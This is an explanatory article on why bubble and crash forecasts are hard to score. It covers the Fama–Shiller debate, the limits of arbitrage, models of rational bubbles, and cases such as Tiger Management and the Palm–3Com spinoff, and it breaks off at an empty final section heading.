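# Predicting market crashes: why short-horizon bubble forecasts are hard to score

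## Bubbles, crashes and what a forecaster of one claims

In finance, a bubble is a price that stays well above what an asset is worth because buyers expect to resell the asset for even more. A crash is a large, fast fall in price. Economists, investors and journalists regularly forecast both, but these forecasts are hard to score. Economists disagree about whether anyone can identify a bubble before it ends, and a forecaster who is right that prices are too high can still be wrong by years about when they will fall.

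US house prices in the 2000s are a good example. In 2003 the economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller published a warning about a housing bubble. Eugene Fama assessed it in *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), his lecture for the Nobel prize in economics, which he and Shiller both won that year. Fama dated the warning to July 2003 and followed an index of house prices in 20 cities from then on, in a passage that Econlib (2014) reprinted.

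| Date | Index | Change since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 (warning) | 142.99 | |
| July 2006 (peak) | 206.52 | +44% |
| March 2012 (low) | 134.07 | −6% |
| October 2013 | 165.91 | +16% |

In July 2006, anyone scoring the warning would have called it badly wrong. By March 2012 prices had fallen 35 percent from their peak, but they were only about 6 percent below their level on the day of the warning. (Fama gives 6.7 percent because he divides by the lower figure.) Owners had also used their houses for nine years, which Fama thought was surely worth more than the loss. He concluded there was little evidence of irrational prices in 2003.

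That score is harsh, because house prices normally rise over nine years and even a small fall leaves a buyer far short of what most buyers would have expected. The harsh scorer and the lenient one use the same index but disagree about what the warning claimed.

### What an asset is worth

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth given the income it will pay its owners, discounted for time and risk. For a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate forever, the sum of all the discounted dividends shrinks to one line, known as the Gordon model:

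P = D / (r − g)

Here D is next year's dividend, g is its yearly growth rate, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for waiting and bearing risk. The formula works only if r is larger than g.

If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and investors require an 8 percent return, its value depends on how fast the dividend grows. At 4 percent a year, the share is worth $1/(0.08 − 0.04), or $25. At 6 percent, it is worth $1/(0.08 − 0.06), or $50. Two careful analysts can easily differ by two percentage points about growth over the coming decades, which in this example doubles the value.

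A new technology makes this worse, because nobody has a long record to extrapolate from. The added uncertainty about growth also raises a share's value by itself. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, give an example with a discount rate of 20 percent and a share selling at 50 times its dividend. If investors know the growth rate for certain, it has to be 18 percent to justify that price. If they know only that it lies somewhere in a range, with every value equally likely and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06 percent is enough. This is because value climbs ever more steeply as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, so high growth rates add more to the value than low ones take away.

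The growth rates in that example range almost up to the discount rate of 20 percent, where the formula's value grows without limit. About three-fifths of the share's value comes from the 7 percent of cases in which growth is within one point of the discount rate. So a reasonable price can depend mostly on an unlikely success, and no one can check its odds beforehand.

Because many technology firms paid no dividends, Pastor and Veronesi used a model of the ratio of a firm's market value to its book value instead of this toy version. In their model, competition wipes out a firm's extra profits at a random date. They then asked how uncertain investors must have been to pay the prices of March 2000. They judged that level of uncertainty "high but plausible", partly because it also fits how volatile the shares were. They argue that the prices can be explained without irrationality, not that investors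 were fully rational.

Fama made a rougher calculation about the same boom. He said in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Eugene Fama* (2007) that about 1.4 companies as successful as Microsoft would have justified the combined value of all internet stocks. The figure makes the prices look less absurd, but it does not show how likely one or two new Microsofts were, or how much of their profit would go to companies that investors could already buy.

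### Run-ups, drawdowns and crashes

Because people can argue indefinitely about value, it helps to have terms that refer only to prices. A run-up is a large rise in price over a stated period, whether or not it is a bubble. A drawdown is the percentage fall from an earlier peak. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology stocks, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, a run-up of 353 percent in about three and a half years. By October 2002 it was back at 1,114, a drawdown of 78 percent. Pastor and Veronesi accept these figures but doubt that there was a bubble.

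A crash is a drawdown of at least a stated size within a stated time, and researchers have to choose both. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017), which finds that industry run-ups raise the odds of a crash without lowering average returns, defines a crash as a fall of 40 percent within two years. It uses a short window so that a forecaster can't call a bubble in 1996 and claim credit for a crash in 2000. These thresholds are meant for industries in the stock market, and the fall in US house prices, 35 percent over almost six years, would not meet them.

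### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this is a bubble and it will burst by next year" makes three claims, about value (the price is above fundamental value), direction (the price will fall) and timing (it will fall by next year). Each can be true or false more or less independently of the others.

An overpriced share doesn't have to fall. If a share worth $25 sells for $50, the price can stay at $50 for eighteen years while dividend growth of 4 percent a year raises the share's value to match. The owner does badly, but there is no crash. A fairly priced share can also fall a long way on bad news. In models like Pastor and Veronesi's, the ratio of price to earnings tends to fall simply because people learn how much a technology is worth. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies these models to AI stocks and notes that they don't predict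 when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

Evidence about value is only very weak evidence about timing, and overlooking this is the mistake that matters most for forecasting. In 1984 Shiller tested how well the dividend yield, which is the dividend divided by the price, predicted the return on US stocks over the following year. The results, reprinted in CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Bursting the Bubble* (2021), show that a high price relative to dividends tended to come before a poor year. For 1946–83, the period with the best fit, Shiller's equation gives an expected return after inflation of about 10 percent when the yield is 5 percent, and about zero when the yield is 3 percent. But the typical error was 17 percentage points, and over the different periods the yield explained between 0 and 14 percent of the variation in one-year returns. A 3 percent yield was therefore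 a reason to expect a disappointing year, but hardly any reason to expect a crash that year.

Returns are harder to predict from day to day than over several years. Shiller's Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), explains that if anyone could predict daily returns well, getting rich would be easy, and it isn't. Over several years, the effect of an excessive price has time to accumulate. Shiller notes that weather is the opposite, since forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature well but cannot predict next year's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), also reports very little predictability in the short run and quite a lot for the market as a whole over a few years.

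### Fama: show that the end is predictable

Fama is known for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information, which he treats as a roughly true and useful model. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *Fama on bubbles* (Engsted, 2014), he says "bubble" usually means an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition the decline must be predictable, but Fama finds "no reliable evidence that price declines are ever predictable". When he and Kenneth French used dividend yields to forecast the market, their forecasts of negative returns were never statistically distinguishable from zero. In his view, people pick out the episodes they call bubbles only afterwards.

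This is a fair demand to make of anyone who sells forecasts, but it is weaker as an argument that bubbles don't exist. Engsted points out that economists have long studied "rational" bubbles, in which buyers know the price is too high but hold on because the expected gains make up for the risk of a collapse. Such a bubble can burst in any period without a predictable decline, so Fama's evidence cannot rule it out.

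Shiller's objection is statistical. Suppose a market is 30 percent too high and the excess drains away evenly over ten years. That costs investors about 2.6 percent a year, or a hundredth of a percent per trading day, in a market that ordinarily moves about one percent a day. A test on daily returns will almost certainly miss the decline. Collecting prices more often helps little, because the test needs more decades of data. One would therefore expect roughly the same failure to find predictable declines whether or not the market was overpriced.

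### Shiller: prices move too much

Shiller's own test avoids predicting returns. Take a share's price P in some past year, and compare it with P\*, the discounted value of the dividends that its owners actually went on to receive. If P was the best available forecast of P\*, then P\* equals P plus a surprise, and the surprise must be unrelated to P, because otherwise investors could have used P to improve the forecast. The variances then add up:

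Var(P\*) = Var(P) + Var(surprise)

So prices ought to vary less than the values they forecast, just as predicted temperatures, in Econlib's comparison, should vary less than actual ones. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, found the opposite for US stocks. With a constant discount rate of 6 percent, the market between 1880 and 1991 was at times more than twice, and at times less than half, the value its later dividends justified. Anghel and Caraiani (2021) revisited the question and reached the conclusion in their title, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*.

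Shiller concludes from this that psychology drives much of the movement. He describes a bubble as a social epidemic in which news of rising prices draws in more buyers, who pass on the stories that seem to justify the rise. His definition doesn't include a sudden burst. He thinks the word "bubble" misleads people into expecting one, and notes that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reinflated within a few years. If he is right, a forecaster can correctly identify a bubble without being able to say anything useful about when it will end.

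### The joint hypothesis problem

Fama's reply concerns the constant discount rate. If the earlier share that will pay $1 next year sells for $50, dividend growth of 6 percent would justify the price when investors require a return of 8 percent a year. Growth of 4 percent would also justify it if investors had become less afraid of risk and now required only 6 percent, since 1/(0.06 − 0.04) is also 50. Or buyers may be paying twice what the share is worth. To choose between these explanations, an economist has to assume something about r, the return investors require.

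Any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to estimate what the price should be. If the price differs from the model's estimate, either the price or the model may be wrong. Fama described this joint hypothesis problem in 1970.

More data on returns does not settle the disagreement between Shiller and Fama. Cochrane (2013) stresses that high prices relative to dividends are followed by lower returns over the long run, and not by higher dividends. Shiller's theory predicts this because people who overpay earn less, and Fama's predicts it because people who require only 6 percent a year get about 6 percent. According to Campbell's *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2014), both men found that small amounts of short-run predictability add up to something large over longer periods. They disagree about the cause. Fama thinks that people's aversion to risk rises in bad times and falls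 in good ones, and that these changes move prices. In a 2016 conversation with the behavioral economist Richard Thaler, which Chicago Booth Review published, he conceded that it is "terribly difficult" to say how much variation of this kind would be too much to be rational.

The problem therefore limits Fama too. He cannot show that prices were right without a model of his own, and he said on The Joe Walker Podcast (*Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*) that testing such a model takes a lifetime of data.

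An economist can identify mispricing without knowing the right pricing model when two assets will pay exactly the same, because they should sell for the same price. Thaler's favorite example, a closed-end fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, comes close to this. A closed-end fund's own shares trade on an exchange, so anyone can compare their price with the value of what the fund holds. CUBA owned nothing in Cuba, and for years its shares sold for 10 to 15 percent less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, the shares jumped to 70 percent more than the value of the holdings, which had not changed. By Thaler's account, the gap took about a year to close. Fama called this an anecdote. It does show that investors can overpay for months even when they can look up the correct value, but nobody can look up the value of a whole stock market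 or of an industry built on a new technology.

### What each would count as success

Shiller's evidence supports forecasts about long-run returns, and in January 2000 he made one. He wrote that high prices relative to earnings suggested "substantially negative returns, on average, for the next ten years". Such a forecast is right if investors do badly over the decade, even if prices keep rising for the first year or two and no crash follows.

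Fama wants forecasters to state their method in advance and then do better than chance with it. One famous call is not enough, because after every crash reporters find somebody who predicted it. According to WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013), he said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict, say, the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. The Nasdaq and US house prices peaked about six years apart, and even at that rate ten bubbles would take about sixty years.

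## Why an overpriced market can keep rising

Traders who bet against an overpriced share can run out of money before its price falls. Investors who have tried it often quote the Wall Street saying that "markets can remain irrational a lot longer than you and I can remain solvent." They are answering an argument, made by Milton Friedman in 1953 and Fama in 1965, that if a share is worth $25 and sells for $50, informed traders should be able to profit by selling it until the price comes down.

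People usually credit the saying to John Maynard Keynes, but nobody has found it in his writings. His biographer Robert Skidelsky thought it apocryphal, and the Keynes scholar Donald Moggridge knew of no evidence for it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Keynes*. The earliest firmly dated source is a column by the financial analyst Gary Shilling in Forbes of February 15, 1993, cited in the quotation collection WIST (2017). Keynes did make a related point in 1936, when he wrote that investing for the long term is riskier than trying to guess what the crowd will do next. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) opens with that passage.

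A trader can profit from a fall by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. A short seller's potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising, whereas a buyer can lose only the purchase price.

Econlib (2009) objected that a short seller can stay solvent by making smaller bets and repeating them. In its example, a trader with $100,000 knows that a market now at 100 will eventually fall to its fundamental value of 50. Each year, the market is equally likely to drop to 50 or rise by 20 percent. If the trader shorts $10,000 of stock each year, a rise costs $2,000 and a crash in the first year brings in $5,000. The trader comes out ahead if the crash arrives within four years, which has a 15 in 16 chance of happening.

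This is a good answer to the saying, but it depends on the 50 percent yearly chance of a crash. If the chance is only 10 percent, the trader expects to lose $1,800 in the first year from rises and gain $500 from a crash. Waiting for a higher price doesn't make the bet profitable, because the expected gain from a crash always stays below $1,000. Someone who bought the market instead would expect to earn 13 percent in that first year. In both cases, the trader knows exactly what the market is worth and that the price will get there. Whether to short or buy depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the crash happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

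Economists call traders who bet on prices returning to fundamental value arbitrageurs. They call the obstacles these traders face the limits to arbitrage.

### Noise trader risk

De Long and colleagues showed that other people's mistakes can themselves be a risk. Their model contains "noise traders", who trade on worthless information they believe is useful, and sophisticated investors, who do not. The model has two assets, which both pay the same fixed dividend r forever. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for one unit of goods at any time, so its price is always 1. The other asset comes in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on demand. The sophisticated investors know that it is also worth 1.

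Everyone in the model buys when young and has to sell to the next generation when old. Each generation of noise traders misjudges the coming price by a random amount ρ, which averages ρ\* over the generations. The second asset then sells for

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the noise traders' share of all investors, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of ρ. The 1 is the fundamental value. The next term is the present generation's mood, and the one after it is the noise traders' average optimism. The last term is a discount, which investors demand because they don't know what mood the next generation will be in. If half of all investors are noise traders, r is 5 percent, and the present generation is 0.21 more optimistic than usual, the price is 0.10 higher than usual.

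A sophisticated investor who sees a price of 1.10 wants to short the asset. But she has to buy it back one period later, when the noise traders may be even more enthusiastic. She therefore makes only a limited bet, and the price stays above 1. The dividend never changes, so the only risk in this market comes from the noise traders' opinions.

The result depends on her short horizon, because she could make a much bigger bet if she could wait until the enthusiasm passed. De Long and colleagues say that noise trader risk matters only when noise traders' errors last at least about as long as the arbitrageur's horizon. They suggest that frequent reviews of fund managers give even long-lived professionals a short horizon. A manager would have faced about fourteen quarterly reviews during the Nasdaq's run-up from August 1996 to March 2000.

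Friedman had also argued that mistaken traders lose their money and leave the market. In the model, moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more on average than sophisticated investors, because they hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. They earn more only when the asset sells for less than its fundamental value, so this result can't explain how the buyers in a bubble survive. Those buyers lose on average, but possibly not soon enough to help anyone betting against them.

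### Performance-based arbitrage

Most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that should be easy. In its example, exchanges in London and Frankfurt trade the same contract to deliver German government bonds, at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits DM6,500 with the exchanges as security. The two prices must eventually meet, so holding both positions until then guarantees a profit. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the Frankfurt exchange immediately demands another DM5,000, and an arbitrageur who cannot find the money has to close the trade at a loss.

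The arbitrageur's clients can make this worse. They don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it, so they judge the manager by past returns. After a loss, they cannot tell whether the manager is incompetent or a good trade has temporarily gone wrong, so some of them reasonably withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage. As a result, managers can lose their capital just when the opportunity is best.

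"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives a numerical example in which an asset is worth 1 and will certainly sell for 1 in the third period, but pessimistic noise traders have pushed its price down. Fund managers have 0.2 to invest, and their buying raises the first-period price to 0.90. The noise traders then become more pessimistic, and the managers lose money. Clients respond by withdrawing some of what is left, so the managers' funds shrink by 1.2 percent for every 1 percent they lose. The price falls to 0.76. It would have fallen only to 0.80 if clients had instead topped the funds back up to 0.2. The managers own fewer shares at 0.76 than they did at 0.90, even though they were right about the asset's value.

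This example is about an underpriced asset, but the same logic applies to an overpriced one, where the arbitrageurs are short sellers. Suppose a fund with 100 of capital shorts 100 of stock, and the price rises 60 percent. The fund has lost 60 and has 40 left, while the shares it must return now cost 160. Another rise of 25 percent would wipe it out. Its lenders want more security and its clients want their money back, so the fund buys the shares at 160 to close its position, which pushes the price up a little further. The price then falls to 50. The fund was right that the stock was overpriced and would lose half its value, but it still lost 60 percent of its clients' money.

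If the fund had shorted only 25 of stock, it would have had 85 left after the rise and could have waited for the fall. But a smaller bet does less to bring the price down. Managers who foresee the danger bet less from the start. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, managers keep some of their money in cash once the chance of deeper pessimism exceeds 35 percent, which leaves the first-period price further from the true value.

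Shleifer and Vishny consider the objection that real funds are less vulnerable than this. Clients may be slow to leave, a fund with many different trades rarely loses on all of them at once, and some funds restrict withdrawals. They reply that lenders often demand their money back sooner than clients do, and that few clients agree to long restrictions because they might get stuck with a bad manager. Hedge funds that restrict withdrawals recover faster after a bad year, as one would expect if withdrawals are part of the problem.

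### Riding the bubble

Noise trader risk and client withdrawals explain why informed traders bet too little against a bubble, but not why they would buy into one. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) gives a reason for buying in: no arbitrageur can end the bubble alone, and each hopes to sell just before the others do. The arbitrageurs in its model therefore let the bubble grow, even though they don't mind risk, have no impatient clients, and together have enough money to end it.

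In the model, the price rises at a rate g, higher than the risk-free interest rate r. At first, good news justifies the rise. At some random date the fundamental value starts to grow only at r, but overoptimistic investors keep the price rising at g. From then on, the arbitrageurs notice the overpricing one after another. Each knows when she noticed, but not how many noticed before her. The bubble bursts once a certain share of the arbitrageurs have sold. If that never happens, it bursts on its own when it reaches a maximum size.

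Suppose arbitrageurs notice the overpricing at a steady rate over twelve months, and the bubble bursts once a third of them have sold. If each sold immediately, it would burst after four months. But if each waits ten months, the first sells in month 10 and the bubble bursts in month 14. By then every arbitrageur has known about the overpricing for at least two months.

The decision to wait comes from comparing two amounts. Let β be the share of the price that would vanish in a crash, and h the hazard as the trader sees it. Over a short time, holding on earns her an extra g − r if the bubble survives, and costs her β, with probability h, if it bursts. She should therefore sell when

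h > (g − r)/β

If the price is growing at 20 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and half of the price is bubble, the threshold hazard rate for a crash is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.5, or 30 percent a year. An investor who thinks the hazard rate is lower than this does better by holding the asset, even though she knows it is worth half its price.

In standard theory this behavior unravels. If everyone knows the latest date at which the bubble can burst, each trader plans to sell a little earlier, the others anticipate this and plan to sell earlier still, and the bubble never starts. Abreu and Brunnermeier found that the unraveling weakens because traders who expect an earlier crash also expect a smaller one, so they have less to fear from being in the market when it comes. Depending on how spread out the traders' awareness is, the unraveling either stops partway or has no effect on the date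 of the crash.

Only the share of arbitrageurs needed to burst the bubble can sell at the high price, so most misjudge the end and lose all their gains from the bubble. In the model, news can also have an outsized effect, because an event that everyone sees can make arbitrageurs sell together even if it contains little information. This is one reason crash dates are so hard to forecast.

The model's weakest assumption is that the price climbs at a steady rate until the crash, which keeps arbitrageurs from seeing each other sell. If each sale slowed the price's rise, a trader could work out how many others had already sold and how long the overpricing had lasted. Abreu and Brunnermeier expected their main results to hold in a model with noisier prices, but they didn't build one.

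### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Hedge funds, private funds that can borrow and sell short, are the closest thing in real markets to the arbitrageurs in these models. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined what these funds owned from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investment managers must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They chose 53 managers from lists published before 1998, so that the sample wouldn't favor funds that later did well. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in value in about two years up to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

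If hedge funds had been correcting the price, they would have held less of this group than other investors did. They held more:

| Share of stock portfolio in technology | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

The big increase in the summer of 1999 came just before the last part of the boom, when these stocks nearly doubled in five months.

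The filings don't show short positions, so hedge funds might also have been betting against the same stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this with the funds' monthly returns. A fund that bet against technology stocks on balance should do badly in months when those stocks beat the rest of the market. Most types of fund did well in those months. The exception was funds that specialize in short selling, which managed only about 0.3 percent of hedge fund money and had no particular bet against technology until July 1999.

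The hedge funds were good at timing their exits from individual stocks. One quarter before a technology stock's price peaked, they owned on average 0.54 percent of its shares. By the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40 percent, and they kept selling as the price fell. A portfolio copying their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5 percent a quarter. Outside technology, copying them would have brought almost no advantage.

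Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers understood that technology stocks were overpriced and deliberately rode the bubble. The evidence that they rode it is strong, but there is weaker evidence that they believed the stocks were overpriced, because a skilled manager who thought the sector fairly priced would also try to own the better technology stocks and sell them before they fell. The study covers only twelve quarters, and the 4.5 percent is only marginally statistically significant. The study also can't show that hedge funds inflated the bubble, since the funds in the sample owned about 0.3 percent of the US stock market.

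### Tiger and Soros

Two of the largest managers in the sample made opposite choices. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet stocks. Tiger sold almost all its technology holdings in 1999, and its Jaguar fund's returns suggest that it was somewhat short the sector. Soros Fund Management had about as little technology as Tiger at the end of 1998. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later admitted that the firm had called the end of the internet bubble too early. In the third quarter of 1999, the firm raised technology from less than 20 percent of its stock portfolio to about 60 percent.

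Clients reacted much as Shleifer and Vishny had described two years earlier. New money came into Soros's Quantum Fund. In October 1999 Tiger lengthened the notice clients had to give for withdrawals from three months to six, but its Jaguar fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Karchmer (2000), in *Tiger Management closes*, reported the firm's closure on March 30, 2000, twenty days after the Nasdaq peaked. In his letter to investors, Robertson blamed the internet craze and wrote that there was "no real indication that a quick end is in sight".

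Technology was not the only problem for Tiger, which has become the standard example of a fund that was right too early. It lost $2 billion in 1998 on a bet against the yen, and according to Fortune (2022), investors began to leave after that loss. Its assets fell from $21 billion to $6 billion in 18 months. *Letter #78* (aletteraday, 2023) reports that investors withdrew about $7.7 billion between 1998 and 2000, which would be roughly half of the decline. The rest was mostly trading losses, including those on the unfashionable shares Tiger owned and on anything it had sold short.

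Druckenmiller didn't get out in time either. The Quantum Fund still held a great deal of technology stock when prices began to fall, and he resigned in April 2000. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote him as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Brunnermeier and Nagel nevertheless judge that Soros's firm, which survived, did better than Tiger overall. Druckenmiller and Tiger's manager both thought technology stocks were overpriced, and they stopped managing their funds within about a month of each other.

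### 3Com and Palm

The example of Palm doesn't depend on whether Robertson was right about what technology stocks were worth. Palm made handheld computers and belonged to the network equipment company 3Com. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold 5 percent of Palm to the public. It announced that it would give the other 95 percent to its own shareholders by the end of the year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Investors who wanted Palm could buy it directly, or buy 3Com and get a share of the rest of 3Com's business as well.

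*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) compares the two companies' share prices. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth about $145, but a 3Com share closed at $81.81. This valued the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, even though it was profitable and had more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times pointed this out the next day, yet the mispricing lasted for months. Lamont and Thaler searched for every similar case between 1996 and 2000 and found 18. In six of them, the parent company was clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary.

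The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short Palm. It avoided most of the usual dangers because it needed no estimate of what Palm was worth and had a planned end date. But a short seller has to borrow shares, and only 5 percent of Palm's shares were in public hands. Borrowing them was very expensive and sometimes impossible. Lamont and Thaler argue that irrational or badly informed buyers had pushed up Palm's price, and that the cost of borrowing shares stopped arbitrageurs from correcting it. The market was efficient in the sense that arbitrageurs could make no easy money, a situation Lamont and Thaler call "market efficiency with very wrong prices".

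Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute that the prices were wrong. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers for a fee that reached 60 percent a year. 3Com could not legally lend the shares it held, so the traded shares were worth more than 3Com's. In their illustration, the price of a $100 traded Palm share might include $28 for expected lending fees and $72 for the claim on the company. The spinoff was also uncertain, because 3Com's board could cancel the distribution and the plan needed a favorable tax ruling. An earlier study had found 84 cases of parent companies worth less than their stakes in subsidiaries, and in 30 percent of them the gap never closed.

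Lending fees could plausibly explain a large part of the gap. After subtracting $10 for cash, 3Com's closing price implied a value of about $47 for each Palm share inside it, half the price of a traded Palm share. Fees of 50 percent a year until the planned deadline in December would explain a difference of a little more than a third. Doubts about the distribution would have to explain the rest. Cherkes and colleagues admit that one puzzle remains, because some investors must have owned traded Palm shares without lending them out, and so paid a price that included the fees without collecting them. They suggest that these investors doubted the distribution would happen.

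Even on this account, Palm's quoted price was well above the value of a claim on its business. The high lending fees were a sign of how many traders wanted to bet against the stock. Correcting the price required more shares to sell, which became available when 3Com distributed its stake on July 27.

### Were the prices of 1999 rational?

Pastor and Veronesi argue that uncertainty about growth could justify the Nasdaq's prices in March 2000. If they are right, much of this evidence has a different meaning. Hedge funds would have been holding promising companies at fair prices rather than riding a bubble, and Robertson would have misjudged a new technology. The boom was concentrated in stocks with high prices relative to sales, which fits this view as well as it fits a bubble, because firms with very uncertain futures should have both high prices and large price swings.

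Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, cited by Brunnermeier and Nagel, calculated that the peak prices of several hundred internet companies made sense only if their earnings would grow, on average, faster than those of some of the fastest-growing single firms in history. Investors would also have had to accept a return of zero for decades. Even if a few future giants were to justify the price of the whole sector, their profits would have to show up in the sector's total earnings, and an economy has room for only so many giants. This makes the rational account look strained for internet stocks, but less so for the Nasdaq as a whole, which also contained large and profitable companies.

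Palm's price is harder to explain by uncertainty about growth. Palm's prospects, however large, applied equally to the shares trading on the market and to those 3Com held, so uncertainty about them cannot explain why one cost twice as much as the other. The remaining explanations are the fees for borrowing shares, doubts about whether 3Com would distribute its Palm shares, and inattentive buyers. But as with the CUBA fund, such a gap is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

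Tiger's losses don't show whether the market was overpriced, either. Up to March 2000, a fund that had correctly identified a bubble would have reported much the same results as one that had underestimated the internet.

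## Why the crash date stays uncertain when the overpricing is known

When Julian Robertson closed Tiger in March 2000, he saw no sign of a quick end to the technology boom, although the Nasdaq had already peaked. Knowing exactly what every technology stock was worth might not have helped him. In a simple model from the 1980s, everyone knows that a price is too high, and by how much, but nobody can tell when it will fall.

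### A bubble that bursts at random

Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson published the model in 1982. In its simplest form, investors don't mind risk and can earn a monthly interest rate r on cash. They will pay a price P for a share such that

P = (expected dividend + expected price next month)/(1 + r)

The share's fundamental value F obeys the same rule, with next month's fundamental value in place of next month's price. Call the rest of the price B, for bubble, so that P = F + B. Subtracting the equation for F from the equation for P removes the dividend and leaves

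expected B next month = (1 + r)B

Investors will therefore hold an overpriced share as long as they expect the overpriced part to grow, on average, as fast as money in the bank. The equation doesn't limit how large that part can get.

Blanchard and Watson then let the bubble burst. Each month it survives with probability q, in which case it grows by a factor of (1 + r)/q. Otherwise it vanishes and the price drops to F. On average, next month's bubble is

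q × (1 + r)B/q + (1 − q) × 0 = (1 + r)B

which is what investors require. Dividing by q pays them for the risk of a collapse, so a bubble that is more likely to burst has to grow faster while it lasts.

Suppose the interest rate is 0.5 percent a month, the bubble has a 98 percent chance of surviving each month, and a share sells for $100, of which $50 is bubble. While the bubble lasts, that part of the price grows by a factor of 1.005/0.98, or about 2.6 percent a month and 35 percent a year. Over the next month, the share's owner has a 98 percent chance of gaining $1.28 on the bubble part and a 2 percent chance of losing $50. The average gain is 25 cents, which equals a month's interest on $50. A short seller loses 25 cents on average but earns the same amount in interest on the money from the sale. Neither can expect to do better than someone who keeps cash in the bank.

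Investors who dislike risk would want even faster growth as a reward for bearing it. Either way, this is the kind of "rational" bubble Engsted had in mind when he replied to Fama. It will burst sooner or later, but there is no month in which investors should expect the price to fall. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's terms, every investor is always exactly at the threshold for selling.

### The hazard

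In this example the hazard, the chance of a crash in the next period if none has happened yet, is 1 − q, or 2 percent a month. The bubble has a 0.98ⁿ chance of surviving n months in a row, so the chance that it bursts within n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Months from now | Chance that the bubble has burst | Size of the bubble part if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21.5% | 1.35 times |
| 24 | 38% | 1.8 times |
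| 36 | 52% | 2.5 times |
| 60 | 70% | 4.5 times |

In the model, the bubble lasts 50 months on average. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, concludes from the model that rational investors can be certain the bubble will collapse and still be uncertain when.

The best possible forecaster would know the share's fundamental value, the size of the bubble and the hazard. If asked every January whether the bubble will burst that year, she would say that the chance is 21.5 percent, so probably not. She would give this answer between four and five times on average, the last time in the year of the crash. A commentator who predicts a crash every January would be wrong between three and four times on average before being right. In the year of the crash, he would look like the better forecaster, although he knows less.

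A bubble's hazard is its chance of crashing in a given month if it has survived until then. If a forecaster knows the hazard and knows that it is constant, her estimate of the chance of a crash in the next year should stay the same however long the bubble has lasted. If she knows it is constant but not how high it is, her estimate should fall as the bubble survives. Suppose she initially thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent or 4 percent a month. She should then put the chance of a crash in the first year at 25 percent. If the bubble survives three years, the lower hazard has become about three times as likely as the higher one, and she should put the chance for the fourth year at only 18 percent. Commentators often treat each year without a crash as making one more likely the next year, which can be right only if they have some reason to think the hazard rises with the bubble's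 age.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a forecaster everyone trusts announces that the bubble will certainly vanish next month. Nobody will pay $50 today for something that will be worth nothing in a month, so the bubble vanishes now. The forecaster correctly predicted a crash but got the date wrong because people believed the forecast.

A less certain warning has a similar but smaller effect. If investors learn that the bubble has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the month, and still expect it to be worth $51.28 if it does, they will pay about $25.50 for it today. The share price immediately falls from $100 to about $75.50. It could stay at $100 only if investors expected the bubble to double if it survived the month.

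A forecast of the exact date can therefore come true only if the people who could act on it don't hear it or don't believe it. A long public record of correctly dated crashes is unlikely, because a forecaster who built one would attract followers who sold before the predicted date. By contrast, if investors already agree with the good forecaster that the chance of a crash is 2 percent a month, publishing her estimate gives them no new reason to sell.

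### What would make the date easier to forecast

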